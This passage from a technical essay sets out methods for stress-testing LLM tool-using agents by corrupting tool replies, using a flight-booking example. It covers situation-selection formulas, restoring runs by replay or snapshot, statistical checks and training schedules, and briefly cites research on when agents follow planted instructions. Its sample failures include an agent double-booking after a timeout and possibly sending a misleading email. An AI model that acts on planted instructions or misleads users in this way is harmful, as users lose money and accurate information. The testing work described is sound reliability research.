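For the last situation, this is 2/6 + √(2 × ln 30 / 6) = 0.33 + 1.06 ≈ 1.40. This situation has led to new behaviour at the same rate per choice as a booking at the first attempt, but the tester has chosen it half as many times, so it comes first.

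The tester picks one of the six recordings that reached this situation. In this recording, the airline refused the first booking because the fare was gone. The agent then found a flight at €280 and booked it. The tester restores the moment when the airline has reserved the seat but the agent hasn't yet read the confirmation, and delivers a timeout error instead.

The agent books the flight again, and the booking tool reserves a second seat. None of the earlier runs contains two confirmations in a row, so this counts as new behaviour. The outcome check also finds two tickets where the user wanted one.

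The tester has now chosen this situation seven times, and it has led to new behaviour three times. Its value rises slightly to 1.42, so the tester chooses it again. If four more tries lead to no new behaviour, the tester will move on to the booking at the first attempt.

At this scale, the formula spreads the runs fairly evenly, much as Legolas does, because the part that favours neglected situations (0.75 to 1.06) outweighs the part that rewards new behaviour (0.17 to 0.33). A smaller weight on neglected situations would focus the search more, but that isn't clearly better, because success rates based on 6 or 12 runs are so uncertain.

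Before there are any counts, the tester could work backward from the outcome of a successful run. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) describes *lineage-driven fault injection*, which targets the dependencies whose failure is most likely to spoil an outcome. In a successful Lisbon run, the final email depends on the price and the booking confirmation, but not on a hotel search the agent also made. The tester could therefore leave the hotel search until last.

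### Why the old ending doesn't fit

An agent tester can't replay the recorded ending as AFLNet does, because the agent chooses its own calls after the corrupted reply.

Only the part of the run before the corruption can be reused, and after that the tools have to work normally. In the recording, the agent emailed the user after the booking confirmation. After the timeout, it books again instead, and the recording contains no reply to that call. Even if the agent makes a recorded call, the old reply may be wrong. For example, a recorded list of bookings would show one seat when the airline has now reserved two.

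### Returning to a situation

Returning to an earlier point in a run requires restoring both the agent's transcript and the tools' data. If only the transcript is restored, it will include a refused booking that the airline's database doesn't contain.

*The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026), which studies when agents decide to follow planted instructions, shows how to restore both in a simulated environment. It repeats the recorded tool calls in AgentDojo, which restores the tools' data exactly. It then checks that the rebuilt prompt matches the recorded one byte for byte and lets the agent continue from there several times, producing *branches* that differ only in what the agent does after that point. The method doesn't need access to the model's internals, so it works with models available only over the internet. A tester who corrupts replies would stop one step earlier, before the agent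 has read the reply.

The other option is to save the tools' data and load it later. *SPROUT* (2026) does this when training software-engineering agents. A language model reviews an earlier attempt and suggests steps where a new attempt could branch off, up to four in one round and three in the next. It can suggest only steps that have both an exact snapshot of the environment and the matching conversation.

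Repeating the calls requires less storage than keeping snapshots, but it works only if the tools return the same results again. A simulated airline can return the same fares each time, but a real airline's fares may have changed. Snapshots avoid this problem for tools that run on the tester's own machines.

Protocol fuzzers also use snapshots to save time. SnapFuzz copies a server that has already started and keeps its files in memory, so it avoids most of the start-up and clean-up work between runs. But it still has to send the messages that lead to the chosen state. Nyx-Net runs the server in a virtual machine and can save the whole machine partway through a session. It can then test many versions of a late message without sending the earlier ones again. Nyx-Net's approach is closer to what an agent tester needs. The tester could save a virtual machine containing the tools, along with the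 transcript, and wouldn't need to save the language model.

Suppose a full agent run takes five minutes and the chosen situation occurs halfway through. Restoring that situation shortens each run by about 2.5 minutes, so a tester can do at most twice as many runs in the same time. Much more time is saved when the situation is rare. Only 6 of the 40 clean runs reached a confirmation after a refusal, so a tester starting from the beginning would need 6.7 runs on average, or 33 minutes, to reach one. With the situation restored, each test takes about 2.5 minutes.

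This relies on the recordings being typical. Twenty branches from one recording show how the agent reacts after that history, including any odd choices it made earlier, so the tester should spread the branches over all six recordings.

### What a day of testing buys

If an agent run takes five minutes, one worker (a copy of the agent with its own tools) completes 288 runs a day. Matching AFLNet's 1.7 million in a day would take about 6,000 workers. Adding workers shortens the total time but doesn't reduce the cost of each run.

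Legolas is a more realistic guide to how many runs an agent tester has time for. Its 2,000 runs took 2.7 to 54.6 hours per system. The same number of five-minute agent runs would take one worker about a week, or ten workers about 17 hours.

One worker would spend the first 200 minutes of a day on the 40 clean runs, leaving 1,240 minutes for about 500 branches of 2.5 minutes each. That is about 25 branches for each of 20 situations, but less than one for each of the 576 possible pairs of labels in the earlier example. Halving the length of a run may not halve its price, because the model also has to read the restored transcript at the start of each branch.

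Checking the results also takes time. A graduate student on the Legolas team needed one to two weeks per system to examine suspicious runs and confirm bugs. An automatic check can count duplicate tickets, but a person may have to decide whether an agent's misleading email was a reasonable response to the replies it received.

### Separating an effect from chance

Even clean runs of the same task often end differently, so the tester needs to compare corrupted branches with clean ones that start from the same situation.

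Suppose the tester follows up the double booking with ten branches in which the agent gets the timeout and ten in which it gets the true confirmation. The agent fails in five of the corrupted branches and two of the clean ones. This looks like a large effect, but Fisher's exact test shows how easily it could be chance. The test takes the seven failures as given and calculates how often a random distribution over the 20 branches would be at least this uneven:

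`p = 2 × (11,340 + 2,100 + 120) / 77,520 ≈ 0.35`

The three numbers in brackets are the numbers of ways to get five, six or seven failures among the corrupted branches. The factor of 2 covers equally uneven results in the other direction, and 77,520 is the number of ways to distribute seven failures over 20 branches. If the timeout had no effect, a result at least this uneven would occur about 35% of the time, so this result doesn't show that the timeout does harm.

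With the same failure rates, *p* is about 0.10 for 20 branches of each kind and about 0.03 for 30 of each kind. Those 60 branches would take 150 minutes, so one worker could check only about eight suspected failures in a day, with no time left to look for others.

It makes sense to search with single runs and save repeated runs for outcomes that would matter to a user. The follow-up should exclude the run that first raised the suspicion, because that run was selected for having failed. If the tester checks 20 harmless corruptions with a threshold of 0.05, about one will seem harmful by chance, so a surprising result is worth checking with a second set of branches.

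New behaviour also needs to be compared with clean branches. If one in five clean branches contains a new transition, then the first row of the table, where 2 of 12 corrupted branches contain one, is no evidence that the timeout had any effect.

Combining results from several tasks can reduce the number of runs each task needs. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) studies random errors in a model's weights, not in tool replies. It uses 8 to 13 clean runs and 15 to 25 faulty ones for each of 218 tasks, or 6,814 runs in all. Each task has too few runs to establish a moderate effect on its own, but the combined runs can show an average effect. An agent tester could likewise combine results for "timeout after a confirmed booking" from many booking tasks. This works best if the situations are alike, because an average could hide an effect that occurs in only some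 of them.

### Counts that go out of date during training

When an agent trains on corrupted runs, its behavior changes while the tester is still counting failures. It may learn to look up its bookings after a timeout, so a situation that once produced many failures will produce few. The training system will keep returning to that situation because of the old counts.

One solution is to reduce the old counts each time the agent's weights are updated:

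`new count = γ × old count + latest result`

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.5 and the agent failed in 5 of 10 corrupted runs in some situation. Three updates later, it fails in 1 of 5. Counting all runs equally gives a failure rate of 6/15, or 40%. With discounting, each old run counts for 0.5³ = 0.125, and the rate is

`(5 × 0.125 + 1) / (10 × 0.125 + 5) = 26%`

This is closer to the latest result of 20%, but it is based on the equivalent of only 6.25 runs. With a smaller γ, the estimate reacts faster to changes but depends more on chance. The tester should apply the same discount to the number of times it has chosen each situation, so that it eventually retests situations the agent seemed to have mastered.

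Even with discounting, the recordings go out of date. A transcript from an older version of the agent may contain decisions that the current version wouldn't make, and the current version may reach situations that no recording contains. Training produces new clean runs anyway, which can replace the oldest recordings.

Training also changes the goal, so the selection rule should favour situations where the agent succeeds about 50% of the time over those with the most failures or the newest behaviour. The agent has the most to learn at that success rate.

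*Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) already uses a simpler form of adaptation. Its training system, NoisyAgent, chooses tool replies at random and alters them, gradually adjusting the difficulty of the alterations to the agent's progress.

Too many faults can also harm training. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) made tool calls fail at random during training, with an error that the tool was unavailable, then tested the trained agents without faults. Low error rates made little difference, but a rate of 10% clearly lowered performance on every measure. The paper's explanation is that agents completed too few tasks to receive useful rewards. A rule that places faults where the agent is most likely to fail could cause the same problem with far fewer faults.

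*Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) compares two schedules for how often disturbances occur during training. Increasing the rate steadily made the robot perform worse under normal conditions, while tying the rate to the robot's current performance largely avoided this. For agents, this suggests keeping some clean runs in training and adding faults only while performance on the clean runs holds up. It is unknown whether the result carries over to language models.

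### Comparing four selection rules

To find out whether tool replies are a useful guide, a tester could compare four ways of choosing the next reply to corrupt:

| Rule | What identifies a situation | What counts as new |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | nothing | nothing |
| Reply labels | true replies so far | a new transition between reply labels |
| Tool-call sequences | tool calls so far | a new transition between tool calls |
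| Both | tool calls and true replies so far | a new transition between pairs of call and reply |

The random rule picks a recorded run at random, then a random reply in it. If the 40 clean runs have seven replies each, only 6 of the 280 replies are confirmations after a refusal, and 100 random choices would test this situation about twice. A rule that spread its choices evenly over 20 situations would test it five times. Reply labels could therefore help by directing more tests to rare situations, even if the count of new behaviour adds nothing. A fifth group that chooses evenly among the labels would separate these two effects.

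All four rules should be tested with the same agent, tasks, faults, recordings and way of restoring a situation. If only the guided rules could start from a restored situation, they might outperform the others because their runs used less compute.

The budget should be equal in money or model use, not just in number of runs, because corrupted replies can lead agents to make extra calls. It should include the clean runs and the use of any language model that assigns the labels.

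The main result should be the number of distinct failures that reappear in fresh branches and occur more often there than in clean ones. Counting new transitions would be unfair, because it would judge each guided rule by its own signal. Failures found by any of the four rules should go into one common list. This avoids the bias in the Legolas comparison, which counted only failures found by one rule.

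*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* uses the same random seeds for every method it compares, so that the methods face matched faults. The same approach would work here for the clean recordings and the list of possible faults. The agent's choices would still vary, so each search should be repeated.

With 50 tasks, four rules and 100 runs per search, the comparison needs 20,000 runs. At five minutes per run, one worker would need 69 days, and 50 workers would need about a day and a half. Running every search three times raises the total to 60,000 runs, plus those needed to confirm failures. The analysis should compare the rules task by task, because 100 runs on one task are weak evidence of how a rule performs on others.

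Reply labels are the best single guide only if they beat both random positions and tool-call sequences. If they beat random positions but add nothing to tool-call sequences, a tester can use the calls and skip labelling replies. If the combined rule finds more than either signal alone, the replies contain useful information that the calls lack. If random positions do as well as the rest, the money is better spent on more runs.
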